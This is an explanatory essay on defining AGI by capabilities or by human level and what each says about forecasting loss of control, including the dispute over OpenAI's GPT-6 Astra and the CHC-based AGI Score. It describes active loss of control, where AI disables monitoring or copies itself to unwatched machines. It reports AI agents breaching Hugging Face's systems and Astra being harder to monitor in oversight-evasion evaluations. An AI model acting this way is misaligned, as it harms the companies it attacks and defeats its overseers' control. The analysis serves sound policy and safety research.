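# Defining AGI by capabilities or by human level, and what each tells us about when control of AI could be lost

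## What AGI, human level and loss of control mean, and the argument in brief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, unlike AI built for a single job such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several large companies say they intend to build it, and surveys, forecasting sites and company heads regularly give a year for its arrival. Most of them define its arrival as the point when AI matches human intelligence. Lawmakers and safety researchers often read these forecasts while thinking about when people might lose control of AI. California's Senate Bill 53 already lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in a study for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

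Control of AI could be lost before or after AI reaches human level. Some argue that anyone who cares about control should therefore ask when AI will be able to do certain specific things, rather than when it will reach human level.

### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI differ in what would have to happen for AI to meet them. A human-level definition requires AI to match people. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines AGI as "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans". How demanding such a definition is depends largely on which humans AI must match. Some surveys compare AI with a typical worker, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares it with a well-educated adult, and some forecasters require it to match the top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

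A capability definition names something that AI can do. One example is AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked. A capability definition can still compare AI with people. The review also lists AI that conducts new scientific research at or above the level of human experts, which is a capability definition because it names the work and compares AI with people only on that work.

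Under an economic definition, AI counts as AGI only once it has had a specified effect on the economy. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, gives the example in its briefing *AGI* of AI that generates $100 billion in profits, a figure that reportedly comes from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Accountants could confirm that this had happened, but the confirmation might come late, because profits also depend on customers, prices and regulators, and a capability may exist inside the company that built it well before anybody sells it. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into sector-wide productivity gains, but they caution that software can spread much faster.

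Some definitions in use combine two families. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

### Loss of control

In its strict sense, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly those words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review for policymakers, also includes cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost.

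Other definitions of loss of control are weaker. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The announcement defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That might well include an agent that its operators failed to stop for an afternoon, even if they regained control by evening. Stix and colleagues sort outcomes by degree, from easily contained deviations to human extinction. It is sensible to reserve the unqualified term "loss of control" for the strict sense and to label weaker senses, because a forecast that uses one sense does not apply to the others.

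Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, for example by disabling monitoring or copying themselves to machines that nobody is watching. In passive loss of control, as the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. They keep doing so until they can no longer take the decisions back. This could happen even if the systems do roughly what their users ask.

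Active loss of control requires three things, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Propensity is how readily a system uses a capability against its overseers' wishes, and a system can have the capability without the propensity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses much the same conditions. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, judged that all of them were met in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

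### What a median hides

Nobody knows when any of this will happen, so an honest forecast is a probability distribution over many years, and a single arrival date is a summary of it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains the two usual summaries. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be years apart. Several newspapers confused them when they covered the group's work after AI 2027, its 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. They compared an old modal year with a new median, so they measured the change in the group's forecast from the wrong starting point.

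Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the figures the philosopher Toby Ord reads from it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the distribution peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, a spread that the median alone doesn't show. Ord also splits the distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Preparing only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

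For anyone who wants a warning, the early tail of a forecast matters more than its median. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2040, but one puts a 2% chance on arrival before 2030 and the other puts 20%. A government that needs three years to prepare could wait under the first forecast but would have to start at once under the second. Ord's median for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours is 2038, yet in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin he would not rule out its arrival within nine months.

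Readers also can't tell from a date alone which event the forecaster had in mind. In one large survey of AI researchers, summarised by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though either event could fairly be called human-level AI.

### The argument in premises

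The case for forecasting capabilities runs as follows:

1. "Human level" has no agreed meaning.
2. Loss of control depends on particular capabilities, such as the ability to evade oversight.
3. AI may gain those capabilities before it matches people overall, or after.
4. So forecasts that are supposed to warn of loss of control should target the capabilities.

Anthony Aguirre gives two grounds for premise 1 in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay Keep the Future Human. The first is that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no one level to match. The second is that intelligence has many dimensions, and AI can be far above people on some while it is well below them on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) develops the first ground, arguing that "the level of a human" lacks a reference point until somebody picks the human. A forecaster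 can solve that problem by naming a reference group, as *A Definition of AGI* does. Uneven abilities are a harder problem, because somebody still has to decide how many weak spots AGI may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how, as a result, one definition gives both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how the tester applies it.

Ord thinks that critics of the term go too far. The Forethought essay uses the analogy of hikers climbing towards a cloud, who cannot name the step at which they enter it but were right to plan for low visibility. Ord grants that a concept with such a blurred boundary is least useful near that boundary, and found things "already getting a bit misty" in early 2026. Forecasters are now close to or inside the cloud on many definitions, so this concession supports premise 1 more than the analogy weakens it.

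The glossary of AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, illustrates premise 2 with an AI so good at hacking that nobody could in practice shut it down or remove it from the internet. Such an AI would be uncontrollable whether or not it was any good at law or poetry. But Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control disagree on this premise. Some writers expect loss of control only from AI more intelligent than people, or from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in virtually every domain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If loss of control does require superintelligence, AI will pass human level before control is at stake, and the date of human-level AI would serve as an early warning after all. The premise also fits active loss of control better than passive, because how much people delegate to AI depends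 on price, habit and competition as well as on what the AI can do.

Premise 3 depends on AI capabilities being jagged, meaning far above people's on some tasks and well below them on others. Sarma and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and persuasion may precede AGI under any definition. They also allow for the reverse order, in which a system might satisfy an economic definition of AGI but still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. The premise claims only that the two dates may differ, and how useful the conclusion is depends on the size of the gap. If the capabilities that matter arrived within a few months of human-level AI, in either order, a single forecast would be enough for both.

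Two doubts apply to the whole argument. First, capability alone does not cause loss of control, since a capable system may have neither the propensity nor the opportunity to undermine its overseers. Second, capability definitions can be as vague as the human-level definition they replace. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into families, including capability lists, and finds that no definition in any family is satisfactory in practice on its own.

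### Four questions for any milestone

A milestone is a defined event in AI progress whose date people can forecast and whose occurrence they can check. "AI matches a well-educated adult" is a candidate, and so is "AI carries out AI research without people". Four questions test how well a candidate would serve as a warning:

1. Can we tell when AI has reached the milestone?
2. Must the milestone precede loss of control?
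3. Does reaching it make loss of control likely?
4. Does it leave time to act?

It is easy to run the second and third questions together, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let L stand for loss of control within some period, and M for AI reaching the milestone within that period and before any loss of control. Then

P(L) = P(M) × P(L | M) + P(not M) × P(L | not M)

where P(L | M) is the chance of loss of control given that AI has reached the milestone. If the milestone must come first, the last term is zero, and people who watch for it will miss nothing. If P(L | M) is high, an alarm at the milestone will seldom be false. A milestone can do well on one count and badly on the other. "AI can write a working computer program" very probably precedes any loss of control and tells us next to nothing about whether one will follow.

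Suppose, for example, that over a hundred years a river rose past four metres at a gauge upstream of a town 60 times, and the town flooded 20 times. The river had passed that level before 18 of the floods, and cloudbursts that overwhelmed the drains caused the other two. The town can forecast floods by river level, using four metres as its milestone, or by calendar date, using 12 April, the median date of past floods.

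The gauge and the calendar both pass the first question, because anyone can read them. A milestone of "high water", with no figure attached, would fail it, because residents could disagree about whether the river had reached it. The gauge gave its signal before 90% of the floods, but only half of the floods came after 12 April, the median date. A flood followed on 18 of the 60 occasions when the river passed four metres, or 30%. On the others, the levee held or somebody closed the gates. The gauge measures the water but not the levee, much as a test of capability leaves out propensity and deployment. A 30% chance of a flood is still worth an alarm, whereas the arrival of 12 April hardly changes the odds.

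The calendar gives the town more time to act. If water takes ten hours to travel from the gauge to the town, residents can move their cars but cannot raise the levee, while a known flood season gives the council all winter to prepare. The town's best course is to keep the river level as its milestone and forecast when the river will reach that level, including the chance that this happens unusually early. The argument's recommendation for AI is the same.

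## OpenAI's definition of AGI and the claim of September 2026 that it had been met

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might be AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said without qualification that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had long had a published definition of AGI based on what AI can do, so the dispute that followed is a fair test of whether defining AGI by capabilities avoids arguments over "human level".

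### The words in the charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This is more concrete than "as intelligent as a person", but anyone applying it has to settle several questions first.

"Most" work in the charter's definition could be measured by the number of occupations, the wages they earn or the number of people they employ. In an economy with ten occupations, an AI system might outperform people in six that together employ 35% of all workers and earn 55% of all wages. It would then outperform people at most work as measured by occupations or wages, but not by workers. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing counts. The charter doesn't exclude such work, but other definitions do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,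 Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how common definitions of AGI dropped physical work once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling with it, so that AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Which work is "economically valuable" changes with the economy. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the phrase hides a value judgement, because what counts depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Progress in AI could also make the threshold harder to reach. If AI does some kind of work so cheaply that its price collapses, that work may shrink as a share of economic value, while the share from work AI still cannot do grows.

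"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Whether Astra outperforms him depends on whether speed counts. It is also unclear which "humans" are meant, as is often the case in human-level definitions.

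The phrase "highly autonomous" matters most for control, and it is also ambiguous. A system can be autonomous in carrying out an assignment or in choosing what to do. The second is more worrying, but OpenAI's ambitions for Astra seem to involve only the first. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that people must keep oversight and control of AI forever. If OpenAI succeeds in that, its systems might do most of the world's work without ever choosing for themselves what to do.

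OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in reply which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Even the charter's wording is not always repeated accurately. Fortune (2026), covering the Astra launch, wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as people or better. That version requires AI to do far more of the work than the charter does, but sets a slightly lower standard for how well it must do it.

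### What OpenAI, Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing, Brockman said that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

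News outlets also disagreed about whether the company was making the claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, and quoted the charter definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. The best evidence is Brockman's answer when asked directly whether this was a formal declaration, which Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes from a report in The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, then gives test scores. OpenAI therefore seems to have made no formal claim. Its president gave a personal opinion,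 but he gave it at the company's own press event, and few readers of the headlines would have distinguished it from a formal claim.

Brockman's opinion was also less definite than the headlines suggested. In the Stratechery interview before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to be a point in time that everyone would recognise, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Astra impressed him with its computer use, meaning that it can operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention this capability, and Brockman didn't estimate how much economically valuable work it covers.

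Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. When asked how significant it would be to declare that AGI had been reached, he said that it didn't matter.

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X on Sunday 6 September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train AI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he deleted an earlier post giving the number used for Astra as 300,000, then put it at 100,000. Nvidia makes those processors, so the post was partly an advertisement.

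It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a test that Fortune (2026) described that month as a very unusual metric. In September Huang gave no test. Anyone who had treated his statements as a warning would have been warned twice in six months, about different models and by different standards.

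### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have suggested. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

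The most striking result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The system being tested gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, ran Astra in two ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the same software that connects every company's model to the game. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next.

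The same model therefore scored either well below the maximum or very close to it, depending on whether it had access to its earlier reasoning. Both figures are correct. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with software that suits it. Franzen also cites Nvidia, which reported 100% on the test's public environments in August with a system built around AI models. The higher figure is probably more useful as a warning, because people who want the most from a model will not choose a setup that limits it. At the least, a milestone based on a test score has to specify the setup as well as the score.

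Even a score of 99.9% would not have settled whether AGI had been reached. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than its median human baseline on 96% of levels. It called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said that it was not claiming AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wrote in Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, and such failures would count against a claim that AI matches *all* human abilities. They matter less under the charter's definition, which covers only most economically valuable work, because eight-year-olds do very little of that work.

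Astra's other scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody can add these up into a share of economically valuable work. Many of the older proposed tests of AGI remained untried. For the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, the AGI Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, and the Nilsson Employment Test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Nilsson test is perhaps the closest to a test of the charter definition.

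Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several of a company's systems should not all be credited to the one on sale. This is right about Astra, but it is less reassuring about danger, because the most capable system in existence may be one that outsiders cannot test.

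### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, for a bet about where AI would be by the end of 2027. They include writing legal briefs without inventing cases and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The hardest include writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight of the tasks would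 be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

This has two advantages over the charter. The tasks are written down in advance, and the pass mark limits AGI to two weak spots. Some tasks would still be hard to judge, because people disagree about screenplays, but they would be disagreeing about particular pieces of work.

Forrester, a market research firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so the list is far too strict as a test of *human-level* intelligence. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by switching to the bet, since he had helped to develop an earlier definition that scores AI against a well-educated adult. The complaint has some force. Marcus could reply that the two tests measure different things and that he never promised to use only one, but then he has at least two answers to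 whether a system is AGI.

The list is also a weak guide to when control could be lost, because Marcus and Brundage didn't design it for that purpose. An AI system could fail the tasks on novels, films and biographies and still be able to break into computers and hide from its overseers. It could also pass eight tasks without being inclined to do either.

### An earlier quarrel over Claude Opus 4.5

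There was much the same dispute at the start of the year about a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Cotra disagreed, noting that it could not do various useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She added that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which she thought explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even as they beat human experts on one-off tasks.

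These are good observations about Opus 4.5, but they don't quite refute Ball. The charter's threshold is "most" economically valuable work, so a list of failures disproves the claim only if the failures add up to about half of that work, and neither side had that total. Two well-informed people could therefore agree about nearly everything the model did and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

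Cotra largely accepts this. She grants that the term is vague, tries to avoid it, and finds the question of whether AGI is already here "not the most interesting fight". She thinks people can use phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" to mean wildly different things. She would rather forecast something whose consequences are easy to picture, and she proposes a population of AI systems that could keep itself going if every human died.

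### The definition in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes the leaked test this way, and METR's briefing also refers to profits. Other accounts sometimes don't make clear whether the figure is profit or revenue. The difference is large, because a company that spends heavily on computing can have enormous revenue and no profit.

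Hanna and Bender rightly call this metric much better defined than the others, but the word "could" weakens it. Whether a system could earn that much is a forecast, and the two companies might have had opposing incentives about how optimistic to make it. The number also had little to do with intelligence, since a modest system with a billion paying customers might reach it, and nothing to do with control.

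The contract clause on AGI was apparently gone by September 2026, which may help to explain why Brockman could speak so freely. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI would have had legal consequences, and OpenAI would have needed to defend the claim. Siegler remarks that once the clause was gone, OpenAI could use the term for marketing without those consequences.

### Whose interests the term serves

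Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con*, think the term has always served this purpose. They argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following, and that the promise of AGI helps attract investment and public money while its promoters avoid accountability. They also link this promise to policy, citing the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise asking anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social problems they are trying to cover up.

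The events of September fit this account fairly well. Huang sells the chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But a motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and we can't tell from Hanna and Bender's argument how capable Astra is. OpenAI also reported test results whose meaning doesn't depend on the term AGI. It said that on a subset of the OSWorld tasks, Astra succeeded more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

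A vague term can also refer to a real change. Cotra, though impatient with the term, says that people have built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent" and that are improving very rapidly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that a system's generality is separate from its intelligence. A pocket calculator, he said, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. That position is coherent, but it puts the milestone years before Astra, so it gives no reason for alarm in September 2026 in particular.

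### What the declaration told anyone about control

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by capabilities, yet people still disagreed about whether the definition had been met. A milestone that people can check must also specify the tasks, the test setup and the pass mark. The charter definition is clear in extreme cases. No system met it in 2015, and an AI that did nearly all paid work better than people would meet it on any reading of "most". Astra fell in the wide range between these cases, where a warning would have been most useful.

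AI could also become hard to control before it meets the definition. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A system could do that and still be very bad at other work, such as accountancy. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, before Brockman's announcement but after Huang's first one. That was loss of control only in a weak sense, but it happened without any agreement that AGI had been reached.

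The declaration was also poor evidence that loss of control had become likely. Other news from the launch was more relevant. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet but acknowledged that it was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and described this decline in monitorability as serious. On the day that Huang celebrated the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, and whether Astra counts as AGI does not help decide which response was better.

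Brockman spoke on the day of release, when the model was already on its way to customers, which left little time to act on what he said. OpenAI had assessed Astra's cybersecurity capabilities earlier. When it determined that Astra might reach the critical level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI both wrote that threshold and judged whether Astra had met it, so outsiders have reason to be wary of it too. Still, this narrower threshold changed what the company did with the model before launch, and there is no sign that the question of AGI did.

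## The 2025 proposal to score AI against human cognitive abilities

In October 2025, nearly a year before the argument over Astra, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the paper includes a list of tasks, a test and a pass mark. It takes a well-educated adult as its standard, lists what such a person can do mentally, and gives points for each item. An AI system that gets all 100 points counts as AGI. This is probably the most serious attempt yet to make "human level" measurable, so it is a fair test of whether a carefully built human-level definition can warn people about loss of control.

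### A map of human abilities

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. For more than a century, researchers have given people large sets of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the three layers into which CHC theory sorts these abilities: a single factor of general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, at least roughly.

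Hendrycks and colleagues used ten broad abilities and left out those that depend on the body, such as touch and motor skill. Each of the ten is worth 10 points. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
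| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
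| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks sound easy, such as saying whether two made-up words rhyme, or what the main conflict was in a film the system watched last weekend. Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones that are scored separately. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), 1 for planning, and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

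GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Long-term memory did not improve, and both models scored zero for storage, so a user who corrected a mistake on Monday could not count on the model to remember the correction on Tuesday.

Nobody seems to have published AGI Scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scores on other measures have risen a lot since GPT-5 was scored. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which GPT-4 scored 126, the best model of November 2025 scored 153 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. These numbers can't be converted into AGI Scores. Particular abilities can also improve very quickly. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the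 same test of unfamiliar games that Astra did so well on within months. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore a poor guide to current AI, although the method may still be sound.

### Breadth and depth on separate axes

Google DeepMind had taken a different approach two years earlier. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each system is also either narrow or general. Under this scheme, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a superhuman narrow system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging general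 one.

A general system is assigned the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. But Morris and colleagues proposed no set of tasks and would only guess that the share a system must pass is very high, so nobody could use their levels to settle an argument about a particular model. The division into narrow and general is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

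The 2023 framework handles some points relevant to control better than the 2025 score does. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI used as a tool to AI that acts as an independent agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters for safety, since a system that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. They lean towards including dangerous capabilities, such as deception, in any test of AGI, whereas *A Definition of AGI* does not test for them.

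They expected the most extreme risks to appear mainly at the top two levels of general AI, exceptional AGI and superintelligence. This is reasonable if an AI system must be good at nearly everything before it can outwit its operators, but less so if a few outstanding abilities are enough.

DeepMind's more recent writing also treats AGI as one stage in a longer progression. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from November, Genewein (2026) describes general intelligence as a continuum and sets out four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Nothing obvious stops recursive self-improvement from starting before AI matches people at vision or hearing. If it did, AI could be progressing towards superintelligence while its AGI Score was still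 well below 100%.

### Which humans?

Anthony Aguirre's first objection to "human level" was that people differ too much for there to be one level. DeepMind's own definitions support this, since each sets a different standard. *Levels of AGI* compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a third DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, requires only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, co-authored all three.

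Most adults can't program, so an AI system that can write a simple working script is already better at programming than the median adult. To match the median *skilled* adult, it has to be better than half of all programmers, which might take years of further progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using one kind of person as their standard, though a rather unusual one. A score of 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, including keeping a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly. They acknowledge that this describes a "highly proficient" individual, not just someone with a degree. Many professors would score below 100%. Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI in Keep the Future Human is much more demanding. It requires top expert performance at essentially every cognitive task, and Aguirre says that no human has that kind of intelligence.

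It's also doubtful that any of these people is the right one to compare AI with if the worry is control. Control depends on how AI compares with its overseers, so it matters more whether AI can outdo the engineers who guard a company's servers than whether it can match a well-educated adult.

### Why an average misleads

Aguirre's second problem, that intelligence has many dimensions, would remain even if everyone agreed on the reference person. AI capabilities are uneven. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

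A total score is more informative for people than for AI because human abilities tend to correlate. Someone who does well on vocabulary tests will probably do better than average on puzzles too, so an overall score helps predict abilities that weren't tested. CHC theory was developed from these correlations in humans, and an AI system with a different design and training history need not share them. Knowing that GPT-5 was very good at calculus would not have helped anyone guess whether it could remember a conversation from the day before.

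Yoshua Bengio said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that it had become meaningless to think of AGI reaching human levels, because AI would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). If capabilities stay uneven, there may be no single AGI moment to wait for, and AI might already have dangerous capabilities. Bengio therefore called for careful scientific evaluation of what AI systems can do. His phrase "in the wrong hands" refers to misuse by people, but the reasoning also applies to loss of control, because overseers who are waiting for one moment may overlook an ability that already matters.

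Bengio also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but there is less tension here than there seems to be, because the paper warns that its total "could be misleading" and recommends publishing the whole profile. It gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would badly limit what the system could do.

One response is to calculate the total differently. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

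M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

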